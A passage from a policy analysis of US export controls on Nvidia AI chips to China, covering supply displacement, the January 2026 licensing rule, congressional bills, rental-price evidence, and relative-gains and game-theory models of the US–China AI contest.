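The true American share of the loss depends partly on how Nvidia obtains the inputs. If it uses memory and wafers it has already reserved, its own Blackwell and Rubin customers lose out. Judging by the American share of the world's compute, about 75% of that loss would fall on Americans. If Nvidia instead manages to book extra capacity at TSMC, the loss could fall on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips or Apple. If it fell on Apple, people would wait longer for iPhones and American AI companies would lose nothing. Suppose a quarter of the inputs came from phones or new production, and Americans would have received three quarters of the rest. The share would then be 56%, and the American loss would be slightly smaller than China's gain.

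The break-even point is the same for the world's total compute, except that the share has to include B200s for every country. If Nvidia took 75% of the memory from American customers and 25% from customers in Europe and Japan, the United States would lose 2.03 billion TPP, and the world's total would still fall by 1.12 billion.

### The January 2026 rule

Two months before IFP published its test, the United States wrote the same reasoning into its export rules. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that issues export licences, refused applications to sell advanced chips to China by default. It now judges each application separately if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and falls under a limit on memory speed. The H200 qualifies, but the B200,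 with a TPP of 36,000, does not.

To get this treatment, the exporter has to certify that its sales to China will not delay any existing or new order for any of its advanced chips from customers who will use them in the United States, "taking into account normal lead times". It must also certify that the sales will not use foundry capacity that would otherwise produce similar or more advanced chips for American users. Other conditions, such as independent testing of each shipment and a ban on military use, are unrelated to scarcity.

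Read literally, the foundry condition would block almost any new H200 production for China while TSMC is sold out, though it would allow sales of chips already in stock. But the exporter has to provide the evidence, and the rule gives no method for measuring displacement. Nvidia knows its own orders, but it cannot know what TSMC would have made for Google or Apple with the same machines. IFP therefore suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security ask TSMC and the memory makers directly, which the rule allows.

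The rule also caps the total TPP of a given product exported to China at half the total shipped for use in the United States since that product went on sale. IFP estimates that Nvidia had sold just over two million H200s by the end of 2025, about three quarters of them in the United States, so the cap would allow roughly 790,000 to be exported to China.

The cap is a poor safeguard against displacement. It would restrict exports even if TSMC had idle production lines. It would also permit a good deal of displacement, because American purchases in 2024 and 2025 count towards a quota that Nvidia could fill with chips made in 2026. The cap does control how many H200s China gets in proportion to the United States. This matches one purpose the Bureau of Industry and Security gives for the conditions, which is to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's. Another is to protect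 foundry capacity. The cap therefore comes closer to the political claim than to the market claim on which the certifications rest.

The amounts at stake were small compared with American demand. If Nvidia had sold its 700,000 older H200s first, it could have reached the cap by making about 90,000 more, which would have displaced at most 66,000 B200s, less than 2% of its unfilled Blackwell orders. In fact, it made about 250,000 new H200s in early 2026. At IFP's maximum rate, that displaced 187,500 B200s for other customers, or about 5% of those orders. Filling all two million Chinese orders would have displaced many more.

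### The GAIN AI Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act

Some members of Congress wanted to give American buyers a legal right to buy chips before foreign customers. The GAIN AI Act, sponsored by the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, would have required chipmakers applying for export licences to submit a "Certification of Priority for United States Customers", according to Mondaq. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, but Congress dropped it from the final version after Nvidia, with support from the White House, lobbied against it. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from Banks's office, claims that the January rule nonetheless adopted the core principles of his bill.

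Its successor, the AI OVERWATCH Act, is stricter about the best chips and would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. Before licensing weaker chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the exports will not undermine American supply or take foundry capacity from chips meant for American buyers.

The U.S. Senate version of the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April, treats scarcity and rivalry separately. One certification concerns the availability of chips to Americans, including parts such as HBM. Another requires that the export not harm the American lead over the buyer's country in total installed processing power. Exporting unwanted H200s to China could pass the first test but fail the second, because it would raise China's total and leave the American total unchanged. A summary of the July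 version from the Office of Senator Jim Banks mentions the supply certification but not the comparison of installed power.

The bill has broad support. MS NOW's *Bucking Trump, House committee OKs bill to check sales of AI chips* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, despite opposition from Nvidia and from David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI. In December 2026 Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last committee chairman whose consent was needed had agreed to include the bill in the final defence package. Congress had not yet passed that package, though it has passed one every year for more than half a century. If the bill becomes law, the supply test will no longer depend on a rule that the administration can revise on its own.

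### Objections to the displacement argument

Nvidia's position has shifted. In late 2025 Huang told reporters that the GAIN AI Act would be "detrimental" to the United States. A year later, under questioning from Banks, he told a Senate committee that the highest-end chips should go to American companies, and said he did not recall the earlier remark. Nvidia's statements about supply make it harder to argue that sales to China leave Americans with no fewer chips. In January 2026 Huang said that the company had "fired up" its supply chain to make H200s for China, and in November its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, was still telling investors that demand exceeded supply. When demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can sell to China without leaving less for its other customers only if the chips come from old stock or use inputs that nobody else wants.

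In *Export Controls*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, the trade lawyer Thomas Howell argues that Nvidia can produce both the H200 and Vera Rubin without a trade-off because they use different inputs. Vera Rubin is the version of Rubin that comes with Nvidia's own central processor. Howell points out that TSMC makes the H200 on its older 5–4 nm lines and will make Vera Rubin on its 3 nm lines. The two chips also use different generations of memory and different types of CoWoS packaging.

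Howell is right that the finished parts are not interchangeable, but he compares the H200 only with Vera Rubin. The B200, which Nvidia was also struggling to supply, uses the same memory stacks as the H200 and comes from the same family of TSMC processes. Even Rubin's supply is less separate from the H200's than he suggests, since TSMC is converting its older lines to 3 nm and two of the three HBM makers use one process for both generations of memory. Howell also says that Nvidia is prioritising capacity for Vera Rubin, which it would not need to do if the two chips shared no capacity.

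Howell's other objection is that officials who decide whether an export delays an American order are in effect directing a private company's production, and he thinks they will do it badly. He compares this with American regulation of transport and telecommunications in the mid-twentieth century, when agencies controlled firms' prices and operations, a practice the government largely abandoned from the 1970s on. He argues that export controls should serve narrow security purposes and leave the allocation of factory capacity to the market. One can accept IFP's arithmetic about who gets fewer chips and still agree with him. American companies' orders displace one another all the time without anyone proposing a rule against it, so it takes a further argument to show that the government should step in when the buyer is foreign.

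A count of chips also omits revenue. At $27,000 each, the 700,000 H200s in Nvidia's warehouse would have sold for $18.9 billion, with a 25% tariff going to the US government. If no American buyer wanted them at that price, nearly all of this would have been gain. MS NOW mentions analysts who thought sales to China could earn Nvidia up to $30 billion in a year. But the net gain on newly made chips would be much smaller, because Nvidia could have put the same memory in B200s and sold those instead.

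Extra bidders also raise prices for everyone. In *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025), TechInsights expected Chinese buyers to compete directly with existing customers, and thought this might let Nvidia raise its average prices enough to cover the 25% charge. In that case, American cloud companies would help pay the charge on sales to China. Nvidia's shareholders would gain partly at those companies' expense, a transfer that a table of national gains and losses would not show.

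The Chinese buyers gain too, and prices suggest roughly how much. In spring 2026 a server with eight B300 chips cost about $1 million on China's grey market and $550,000 in the United States, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. If such a server goes to a Chinese company that would pay $1 million instead of an American one that would pay $550,000, the number of servers stays the same, but their total value to buyers rises by $450,000.

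That figure is too high as a guide to ordinary trade because American restrictions created much of the price gap. If Nvidia could sell freely in China, the Chinese price would fall. A buyer's willingness to pay also doesn't include any harm the sale does to American security, which supporters of these bills care about most.

### Nvidia's change of production in March 2026

In early March 2026, Nvidia had just made 250,000 H200s for Chinese customers and was still waiting for Beijing to allow their import. It reportedly stopped making H200s and moved their TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin to meet American demand. IFP treats the move as direct evidence of a trade-off, and it is hard to reconcile with the CSIS article's claim that there is "no practical way to shift production" between the two chips.

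TSMC's large customers decide which chips to make long after they book capacity, so Nvidia may have changed its plans for capacity it already had. It probably did not convert production lines in a few weeks. Such a change of plans would still count as displacement, but it would take months to affect deliveries. The reports do not give the number of additional Rubin chips. The effect on packaging may also have been small, because the American firm Amkor reportedly packaged most of China's H200s under an agreement with TSMC.

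Later in March, Huang said that Nvidia had Beijing's approval and was restarting H200 production. Rubin was still as scarce as it had been two weeks earlier. Nvidia evidently thought the Chinese market was worth some of its scarce capacity, perhaps because it did not want to lose Chinese customers to Huawei permanently. Physical scarcity forced the company to choose between customers but did not determine its choice.

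### The fall in B300 rents in November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the United States announced a rule that requires licences for many foreign data centres that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies. If Chinese and other customers compete for the same chips, excluding Chinese customers should leave more for everyone else and bring rents down. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that the rent for a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to an index from Liquid Compute, a New York start-up. Ronit Jain, the start-up's chief executive, said that data centres in Asia that had been counting on Chinese customers were trying to sell their spare capacity to American ones.

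Sellers' behaviour is better evidence of the cause than the price is. Mint reports that owners were offering thousands of B300s for sale after the announcement. Jack Duhamel, who runs a marketplace for such hardware, attributed the increase to the new rule, and one seller gave the rule as its reason for selling. Chinese companies would have used these chips, which were now available to others.

But the price may have fallen for other reasons. After rising from $4.55 for most of the year, it was already falling in October, before the rule. Even at $7.19, a B300 cost 58% more to rent than it had a year earlier, so the shortage was not over. Nvidia was selling Vera Rubin by then, and a better chip tends to lower the rent for older ones. American demand may also have weakened, as investors had feared since the summer.

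Nvidia had also begun to restrict Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* relays a Financial Times report that the company had told its cloud partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms. The instruction applied only to new contracts, and Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it. If the instruction contributed to the fall, the market claim would still hold, because fewer Chinese customers would have meant lower rents for the rest. But Nvidia would then deserve some of the credit given to the government.

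Rents inside China could help separate these explanations. They should also fall if demand for AI is declining generally or customers are moving to newer chips, but rise if Chinese companies are being shut out of foreign data centres. They rose by nearly 10% between mid-November and early December, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026). The blog took this figure from the South China Morning Post, and it rests on the word of a single reseller, so it is suggestive at best. A proper test would compare B300 rents with those for chips that Chinese companies rarely used abroad, such as Google's TPUs.

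The size of the fall is at least plausible. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rented roughly 3–5% of the world's AI compute from data centres abroad, and probably a larger share of the newest chips. Releasing even part of that into a tight market could lower rents by several per cent. But the price data come from a company building an exchange for AI compute and cover less than four weeks. Jain himself described the extra supply as temporary.

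It is also unclear how many of the released chips found new users. American companies can rent a data centre in Malaysia but may prefer one closer to home. One Singapore-based group told the Financial Times that it was "difficult to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the US". Tom's Hardware notes that data centres without enough customers might have to cut back. If they switch off B300s in Malaysia, the Chinese companies that would have rented those chips lose access without anyone else benefiting.

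## Why governments count a rival's chips as their own loss

States trade many scarce goods without treating the trade as a contest. When copper mines produce too little, cable factories in Germany and Japan both pay more, but neither government sees the other's cables as a threat. Displacement alone cannot explain why governments treat chips differently. An American cloud company loses as much when a B200 goes to a buyer in France as when it goes to a buyer in China, yet the January 2026 rule requires proof about displacement for sales to China but not to France.

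The American government counts China's chips as a loss because of what it expects China to do with them. Armed forces use compute, a lead in compute may bring an economic lead, and many people in Washington believe that an early lead in AI will keep growing. These worries are older than the current shortage. Around 2020 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that "both countries increasingly view AI as a zero-sum game", though it thought the rhetoric often outpaced the technology.

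### What a lead in compute might bring

Armies already fight with AI. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a policy analysis on which Späth's institute worked with the Austrian defence ministry, describes the American Maven Smart System. Maven runs on Palantir's data software and Anthropic's Claude, and in February 2026 it helped planners select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. In tests, 20 people using Maven matched the speed of the 2,000-person targeting cell that the United States used in Iraq in 2003. This kind of advantage is relative, because faster targeting helps an army only if its enemy is slower.

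Späth's figures also suggest that this takes little compute. At its peak, Maven handled about 20 billion tokens (fragments of words) a day, as much as roughly 80,000 heavy civilian users. A country with a tenth of the world's AI compute could run many systems of that size, so keeping chips out of China's civilian data centres would not leave its army short of compute for this sort of work. Present military use is therefore a weak reason to count every chip a rival owns as a loss, though future military systems may need far more compute, and so may training a better model than the enemy has.

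IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) makes the economic argument that a country with more compute can support more AI companies and serve more users. It argues that exporting Hoppers, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100 and the H200, would help Chinese cloud companies take customers from American ones. Market share is zero-sum, but incomes can rise in both countries at once. If a Chinese hospital uses an AI model to diagnose cancer earlier, no American patient is worse off. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, criticizes the designers of American policy for almost never acknowledging such benefits.

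Governments probably count a rival's chips as their own loss mainly because they believe a lead in AI will grow. As IFP describes it, if AI systems speed up AI research, the country that can run more of them may improve its models faster, and the better models then speed up the research again. According to the Cairo Review, American officials go further and believe that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead from which the other side can't recover.

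A follower can stay the same amount of time behind a leader even when growth feeds on itself. Suppose a country's AI ability could be scored, and country A scores 100 and country B 50. If both scores double every year, B is always one year behind, even though the gap in points widens. If A's score doubles every year because it has more chips, while B's grows by only 50% a year, then after three years A has 800 and B about 169, and B is more than two years behind. So the belief holds only if a lead in compute raises the leader's growth rate above the follower's, and the follower cannot catch up by copying.

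Copying has worked well so far. Späth finds that open-source models have consistently closed the gap to the best models within months, yet he calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China. These views are hard to reconcile unless a few months' lead is enough to settle something important. Späth also warns that the catching up may not last, because companies are trying harder to stop others from reproducing their models. The Cairo Review mentions critics who doubt the other half of the argument, that adding large numbers of AI researchers would bring AGI quickly. Even with these questions unresolved, a government that thinks there is a fair chance the lead will become permanent has a reason to worry about its rival's next shipment of chips.

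### Counting the lead as a ratio

The Cairo Review traces American policy partly to a speech that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave in autumn 2022. Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips was no longer enough, and that the United States must keep as large a lead as possible. A government with that aim would naturally measure its success by the ratio of its own compute to its rival's.

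IFP's December 2025 report on Hopper chips illustrates this accounting. It estimates that if China received no American AI chips, legally or through smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. With unrestricted H200 exports, the report's summary puts the American advantage at 1.2 to 6.7 times. The body of the report instead gives 2.1 to 6.7 times if American companies fully exploit the 4-bit number format that Blackwell chips support and the H200 lacks, and apparently 1.3 to 4.0 times if they don't.

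Such a ratio can fall even if the United States loses no chips. Suppose American customers get 210 units of new compute and Chinese customers get 10, a ratio of 21. China then buys another 40 units of old H200s that no American customer wants. The ratio drops to 4.2, although the United States still has its 210 units. If Nvidia instead makes those H200s from memory meant for American B200s, the United States loses 1.7 units for each unit China gains, or 68 in total, and the ratio drops to 2.8. Most of that fall still comes from China's gain, because the ratio is more sensitive to changes in the smaller number.

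IFP's ratios also cover only one year's production. The shares in Epoch AI's data imply that the United States had roughly five to seven times China's total AI compute. IFP's baseline of no smuggling also makes the American lead look larger, since smuggled chips may make up a third of Chinese compute. The unrestricted case never arose, because the January 2026 rule capped exports. The estimates still show what the debate in Washington was about. IFP warned that H200s for China would displace Blackwells for Americans if supply was constrained, but this was the last of the six effects in its summary.

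### Grieco's formula

Political scientists distinguish between absolute gains, which are what a state gets from a deal, and relative gains, which are what it gets compared with its partner. Realists, who explain world politics mainly by the struggle for security, think that relative gains often decide whether states cooperate. They start from anarchy, the absence of any government above states. Oye (1985) argues in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that states cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises, because they cannot hand final control over their conduct to a higher authority. A partner may later become an enemy, and it would still have whatever it had gained in the meantime.

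Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) turned this worry into a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

The value of a deal to a state is U = V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is its sensitivity to the gap between them. Suppose a chip deal would raise American income by 5 units and Chinese income by 10. Its value to the United States is then 5 − 5k. If the United States cares only about its own income, k is 0 and the deal is worth 5. The deal is worth 2.5 at k = 0.5 and nothing at k = 1. If k is greater than 1, the United States refuses the deal even though it would raise American income.

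Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, points out that the formula is less strict than Grieco's own wording, which says that a state will refuse or limit cooperation if it believes its partners are gaining more. In Lieshout's example, a state gains 25 and its partner 60, so by Grieco's wording it should refuse. But if k is 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, and the state accepts. The formula seems more realistic here, since states do sign agreements from which others gain more. Grieco also held that k is always above zero, even between allies, which would mean that the United States counts even France's gains in chips as a small loss.

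Lieshout also objects that Grieco ignores what happens if there is no deal, and this objection matters more for chips. A state may dislike how much an ally gains from a defence pact and still sign it, because the alternative is defeat. In the example above, suppose that China could replace most of the American chips with its own and gain 8 units without any deal. The deal then adds only 2 units for China against 5 for the United States, so the United States should want it even more if it cares about relative gains. Much of the dispute over exports is therefore about how much compute China would have without American chips. IFP expected China's output of AI chips to reach only 1–2% of American output in 2026, and concluded that American chips would add to China's compute instead of replacing Chinese ones.

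### What a shared benefit has to be worth

The same formula gives the price of an agreement that shifts compute from one state to another. Suppose an agreement moves t units of compute from the United States to China and makes both countries safer, for instance by reducing the risk of an accident with a powerful AI system. Let that shared benefit be worth R to each of them, measured in the same units as the compute. Then:

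V = R − t

W = R + t

W − V = 2t

U = R − t − 2kt = R − t(1 + 2k)

The giver accepts only if R exceeds t(1 + 2k). The benefit must be worth more than the compute it gives up if k = 0, more than three times as much if k = 1, and more than eleven times as much if k = 5. Both sides receive R equally, so R doesn't change the gap between them. More safety for both can therefore outweigh the giver's worry about falling behind, but it can't reduce that worry.

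Scarcity enters the calculation through the amount the giver loses. If China gains t units and the United States loses d units, the condition becomes R > d + k(d + t). For the H200, this gives:

| What happens to the chips | US loss | R must exceed, if k = 0 | R must exceed, if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China buys old stock that no American wants | 0 | 0 | t |
| Compute moves from one country to the other | t | t | 3t |
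| China's new H200s displace American B200s at 1.7 for 1 | 1.7t | 1.7t | 4.4t |

The column for k = 0 shows the market claim on its own, with the United States wanting compensation only for compute it has lost. The row for old stock shows the political claim on its own. No American loses a chip, yet a government with k = 1 still wants a benefit worth as much as everything China receives. When both claims hold, their effects multiply, and the benefit the United States wants reaches 4.4t.

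Nobody has measured k for either government, and chips and safety have no common unit, so the table is useful for comparing cases but not for predicting decisions. Its figures are also based on safety being worth the same to both governments. A country with more AI systems in use might well gain more from preventing accidents, which would shrink the gap.

A political scientist's blog post, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), argues that the distinction between absolute and relative gains is confused. When two states divide a fixed good, all gains are relative by definition, and any goodwill that follows is a "dividend" from the agreement, not part of the division. That description fits this case, where t is the division and R is the dividend. But a government has to accept or reject both together, so it still needs a way to weigh one against the other.

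### When more than two states compete

Relative gains matter most when there are only two states. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), Duncan Snidal accepts that they impede cooperation in that case but argues that the effect weakens as the number of states grows. If two states out of many make a deal, both pull ahead of the states that stayed out, and a state that refuses such deals falls behind those that accept them.

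Grieco's formula can illustrate the effect if W stands for the average gain of all the other states. Suppose a state with k = 2 would gain 5 from a deal and its partner would gain 10. If they are the only two states, U = 5 − 2 × (10 − 5) = −5, and the state refuses. If there are also nine states that gain nothing, the average gain of the ten others is 1, so U = 5 − 2 × (1 − 5) = 13, and the state accepts.

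The average gives all ten equal weight, which fits AI poorly. The United States and China together hold more than 80% of the world's AI compute, and the United States does not worry about Norway's chips. If the United States gives 90% of the weight to China's gain and 10% to everyone else's, W is 9 and U is −3. The deal fails once China's weight passes 75%. Snidal's argument therefore offers little reassurance about the two leading states, however many others there are.

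The result fits states outside the leading pair much better. Späth argues that these states are in a different contest, because they can get AI good enough for their purposes without building the best models themselves. Brazil, for example, has little reason to refuse a shared data centre just because Norway would use it more. Mosher (2003) disputes even the general result in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, arguing that it rests on two inaccurate assumptions, one of them about how states measure a relative gain.

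### The threat of force

Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) offers a different reply, explaining k, the concern for relative gains, as a result of the situation states are in rather than a fixed preference. In his model, states first decide whether to cooperate, and the one that gains more may then use its gains to attack the other. Cooperation breaks down if the stronger side could attack without heavy losses, but if war would be too destructive even for that side, both can accept what the deal offers.

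The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so a war between them would be ruinous even for the winner. By Powell's logic, k should be low for most of what they trade, and they do exchange hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of goods a year. But k should be high for anything that might make force worthwhile again, which is why the belief in a decisive advantage matters so much in the debate over chips. An AI system that could disable an enemy's missiles before launch would remove the threat of retaliation that keeps k low. Nobody knows whether compute can produce such a system, but a government that thinks it might will weigh a rival's gains in chips more heavily than its gains in soybeans.

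In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist case instead of confronting it, and that Powell, though more helpful, left out other reasons why states are sensitive to relative gains. Dependence on a rival's data centres may be one such reason, because a dependent state can come under pressure in a trade dispute without anyone threatening war. CSET called advanced compute "a powerful point of leverage between nations".

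Lieshout adds that large differences in capability should make states less sensitive to gaps. American policy therefore looks odd, since a country with at least five times its rival's compute should worry little about the rival gaining a few more chips. Perhaps officials expect the lead to shrink, or think that even a small Chinese gain could matter at a critical moment. Fear can also make the gap matter more. The Cairo Review warns that uncertainty about who is close to AGI could lead either government to consider a cyberattack or a military strike on the other's data centres. If both expect that, the use of force becomes a possibility again and Powell's condition for cooperation fails, whether or not AGI is near.

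### Three games

Game theory has simple models of such situations. In each table below, countries A and B choose separately, and each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country has agreed to a compute cap and must decide whether to keep to it. The payoffs run from 4 (best) to 1 (worst):

| | B keeps to the cap | B exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to the cap | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
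| A exceeds it | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by exceeding the cap whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B complies, and 2 instead of 1 if B exceeds the cap too. B faces the same choice, so both exceed the cap and get 2, though both would have preferred 3. The Cairo Review criticises Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for backing the effort to win an AI race between the United States and China after warning in 2017 that such a race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". The two positions are compatible in a prisoner's dilemma, where someone can regret the race and still want their own side to compete.

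If the countries play repeatedly, each can punish the other for cheating, which may make keeping to the cap worthwhile. But *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* notes that a game in which one player can eliminate the other is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because there may be no next round. A government that thinks the first country to reach AGI will win for good has little reason to fear later punishment.

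The stag hunt comes from a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Only one thing changes in the payoffs, which is that keeping to the cap together is now better than cheating a partner who keeps to it:

| | B keeps to the cap | B exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to the cap | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
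| A exceeds it | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A should keep to the cap if it expects B to do so, and cheat if it expects B to cheat. Here, A should keep to the cap if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that B will. The obstacle is mistrust rather than temptation, so inspections and reassurance can help a great deal.

A concern for relative gains can turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, even if the physical facts stay the same. In Grieco's formula, mutual restraint is still worth 4, because there is no gap between the two countries' payoffs. Cheating a partner who keeps to the cap is worth 3 − k(1 − 3), or 3 + 2k, where k measures how much a government minds falling behind. Being cheated is worth 1 − 2k, down from 1. Once k exceeds 0.5, cheating is worth more than 4, and both countries again do better by exceeding the cap whatever the other does.

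Robert Jervis described the security dilemma in a well-known article of 1978: the steps by which a state makes itself safer often make other states less safe. Suppose each country starts with 10 points of security, and that building a large AI cluster adds 2 points to the builder's security and takes 4 from the other's:

| | B does not build | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A does not build | 10, 10 | 6, 12 |
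| A builds | 12, 6 | 8, 8 |

The payoffs come in the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma, and both countries end up less safe. Fear is enough to produce this result, even if neither country wants an advantage over the other. The dilemma depends on how many points each cluster takes from the other country. If it took only 1, both countries could build and end with 11 points, and the dilemma would disappear. Jervis therefore asked whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether a state can tell another state's defensive weapons from offensive ones.

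AI chips do badly on the second test. The same H200 can run a hospital's software or search for weaknesses in a power grid's software, and a satellite photograph of the data centre won't show which it is doing. The evidence is mixed on whether AI favours attack or defence. An AI system that finds security flaws helps intruders, but it also helps owners who find and repair the flaws first.

### Whether AI competition is a stag hunt

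Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, reject the zero-sum view. They define a race as a contest for a rival resource from which neither player can easily exclude the other. AI models, by contrast, are non-rival but excludable, since OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, could exclude Chinese users from the company's models. They say some economists call a situation with such resources a stag hunt, and they conclude that global AI competition looks more like a stag hunt than a race. The "stag" is partly the gains from developing AI commercially and partly the prevention of dangerous mistakes, such as an escalation that starts because one side overestimates the other.

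Babic and Wong are largely right about models, but their argument starts from Trump's decision to sell H200s, and chips fit neither of their categories because they are both rival and excludable. In a short passage on chip sales, they respond to the fear of strengthening Beijing by pointing to lower prices for American households and the leverage America gains when others depend on its technology. The price argument is weak during a shortage, because extra Chinese demand then tends to raise prices.

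The kind of good also has less bearing on the kind of game than they suggest. A game is a stag hunt because of how the players rank the outcomes. Venison is a rival good, yet the hunters in the parable still have good reason to cooperate in catching the stag. So Babic and Wong's conclusion does not follow from models being non-rival, and chips being rival does not refute it.

Different parts of AI fit different descriptions:

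| Part of AI | Rival? | Excludable? | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, while supply is fixed | Yes | Yes | Zero-sum division |
| Published model weights | No | No | Little to compete for |
| Closed models that companies rent out | The model is not, but the chips that run it are | Yes | Trade, with access as leverage |
| Prevention of accidents and false alarms | No | Hardly | Stag hunt |
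| Being first to a decisive military capability | Yes | Partly, through export controls | Prisoner's dilemma or security dilemma |

Most of the disagreement is about the last row. If such a capability exists and a lead in compute delivers it, first place is a rival good, since only one country can have it, and "race" is a fair description. If it doesn't exist, governments are giving up a lot to pursue something that isn't there. Babic and Wong do not discuss the possibility that such a capability exists, while people who fear a decisive advantage tend to assume that it does.

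### How Beijing describes the contest

Chinese official documents contain both views. The State Council's 2017 AI development plan called AI a strategic technology and a new focus of international competition, and set the goal of making China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. By contrast, the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China announced in October 2023, a year after the first broad American chip controls, opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI. It also objects to using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to disrupt the supply chain.

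The later document suits China, which is short of chips and so gains from the principle that everyone should have access to them. A country with most of the chips likewise gains from the principle that a lead is vital to security. Neither government's statements are good evidence of what it would do if the positions were reversed.

China appears willing to give up some compute to depend less on the United States. IFP reports that in the second half of 2025 Chinese regulators banned imports of two weaker Nvidia chips, the H20 and the RTX 6000D, ostensibly to promote domestic alternatives. If Beijing counted every additional chip as a victory over the United States, it would have allowed the imports. The ban suggests that Beijing still cares about its position relative to the United States, but judges it over a longer period and by leverage as well as processing power.

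It is much harder to tell how far Chinese leaders share the American belief in a decisive advantage. The Cairo Review suggested in 2025 that officials in Beijing knew of the idea but had probably not thought through its implications. It warned that if they came to believe American companies were close to AGI, using chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, they might take action against the island that they would not otherwise have considered. This is an outsider's guess, but it assumes only that Chinese leaders would reason about American chips as Washington already reasons about Chinese ones.

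## How export controls and China's responses reinforce each other

Export controls require companies to get a government licence before sending certain goods or technology abroad. The United States has applied them to AI chips since October 2022, and most later revisions closed a gap that Chinese companies or their American suppliers had found in the previous version. The controls also gave China more reason to make its own chips, and eventually to restrict exports that American industry needs.

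### The first gaps, 2022 to 2024

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped exports to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's A100, from 2020, and restricted exports of the machines needed to make them. The controls also reached chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because American law covers some foreign goods produced with American technology. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* calls the controls the biggest change in decades in American policy on technology exports to China.

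Nvidia adapted by designing chips for China that fell just below the thresholds. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the thresholds to catch these chips. Chinese firms had also been ordering chips through affiliates abroad, so BIS required a licence for sales to any company headquartered in China, wherever the buyer's office was.

The 2023 rule covered buying chips but not renting them. Many Chinese companies that could no longer buy the best Nvidia chips rented time on them in foreign data centres, especially in Southeast Asia, as AFP's *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports.

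Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, built up a stock of dies. McGuire (2025), in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies for Huawei's Ascend chips in 2023 and 2024. McGuire, a former US official who defends the controls, says it is unclear how many of Huawei's 2025 chips used these dies and how many used new ones from SMIC, the leading Chinese manufacturer.

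In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) tightened the limits on chipmaking equipment, and the United States restricted sales of HBM to China, extending controls further up the supply chain. China's government responded that month by banning exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. These materials are used in semiconductors and weapons. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

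The minerals ban made the American restrictions more damaging to the United States, although it did not bring China any compute. Beijing could also offer to lift the ban in return for relaxed restrictions.

### Controls as bargaining items

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. In May, days before the rule was to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Reuters notes that replacing the rule took another year and a half, during which data centres serving Chinese customers multiplied in places such as Singapore. In the meantime, BIS resolved one ambiguity by confirming on 31 May 2026 that the 2023 licence requirement still applied to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend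 to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

At first, the Trump administration was stricter about direct sales to China. In April 2025 it blocked the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. That month, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets of electric motors and many weapons. These controls were mainly a response to Trump's tariffs, but the negotiations that followed soon included chips.

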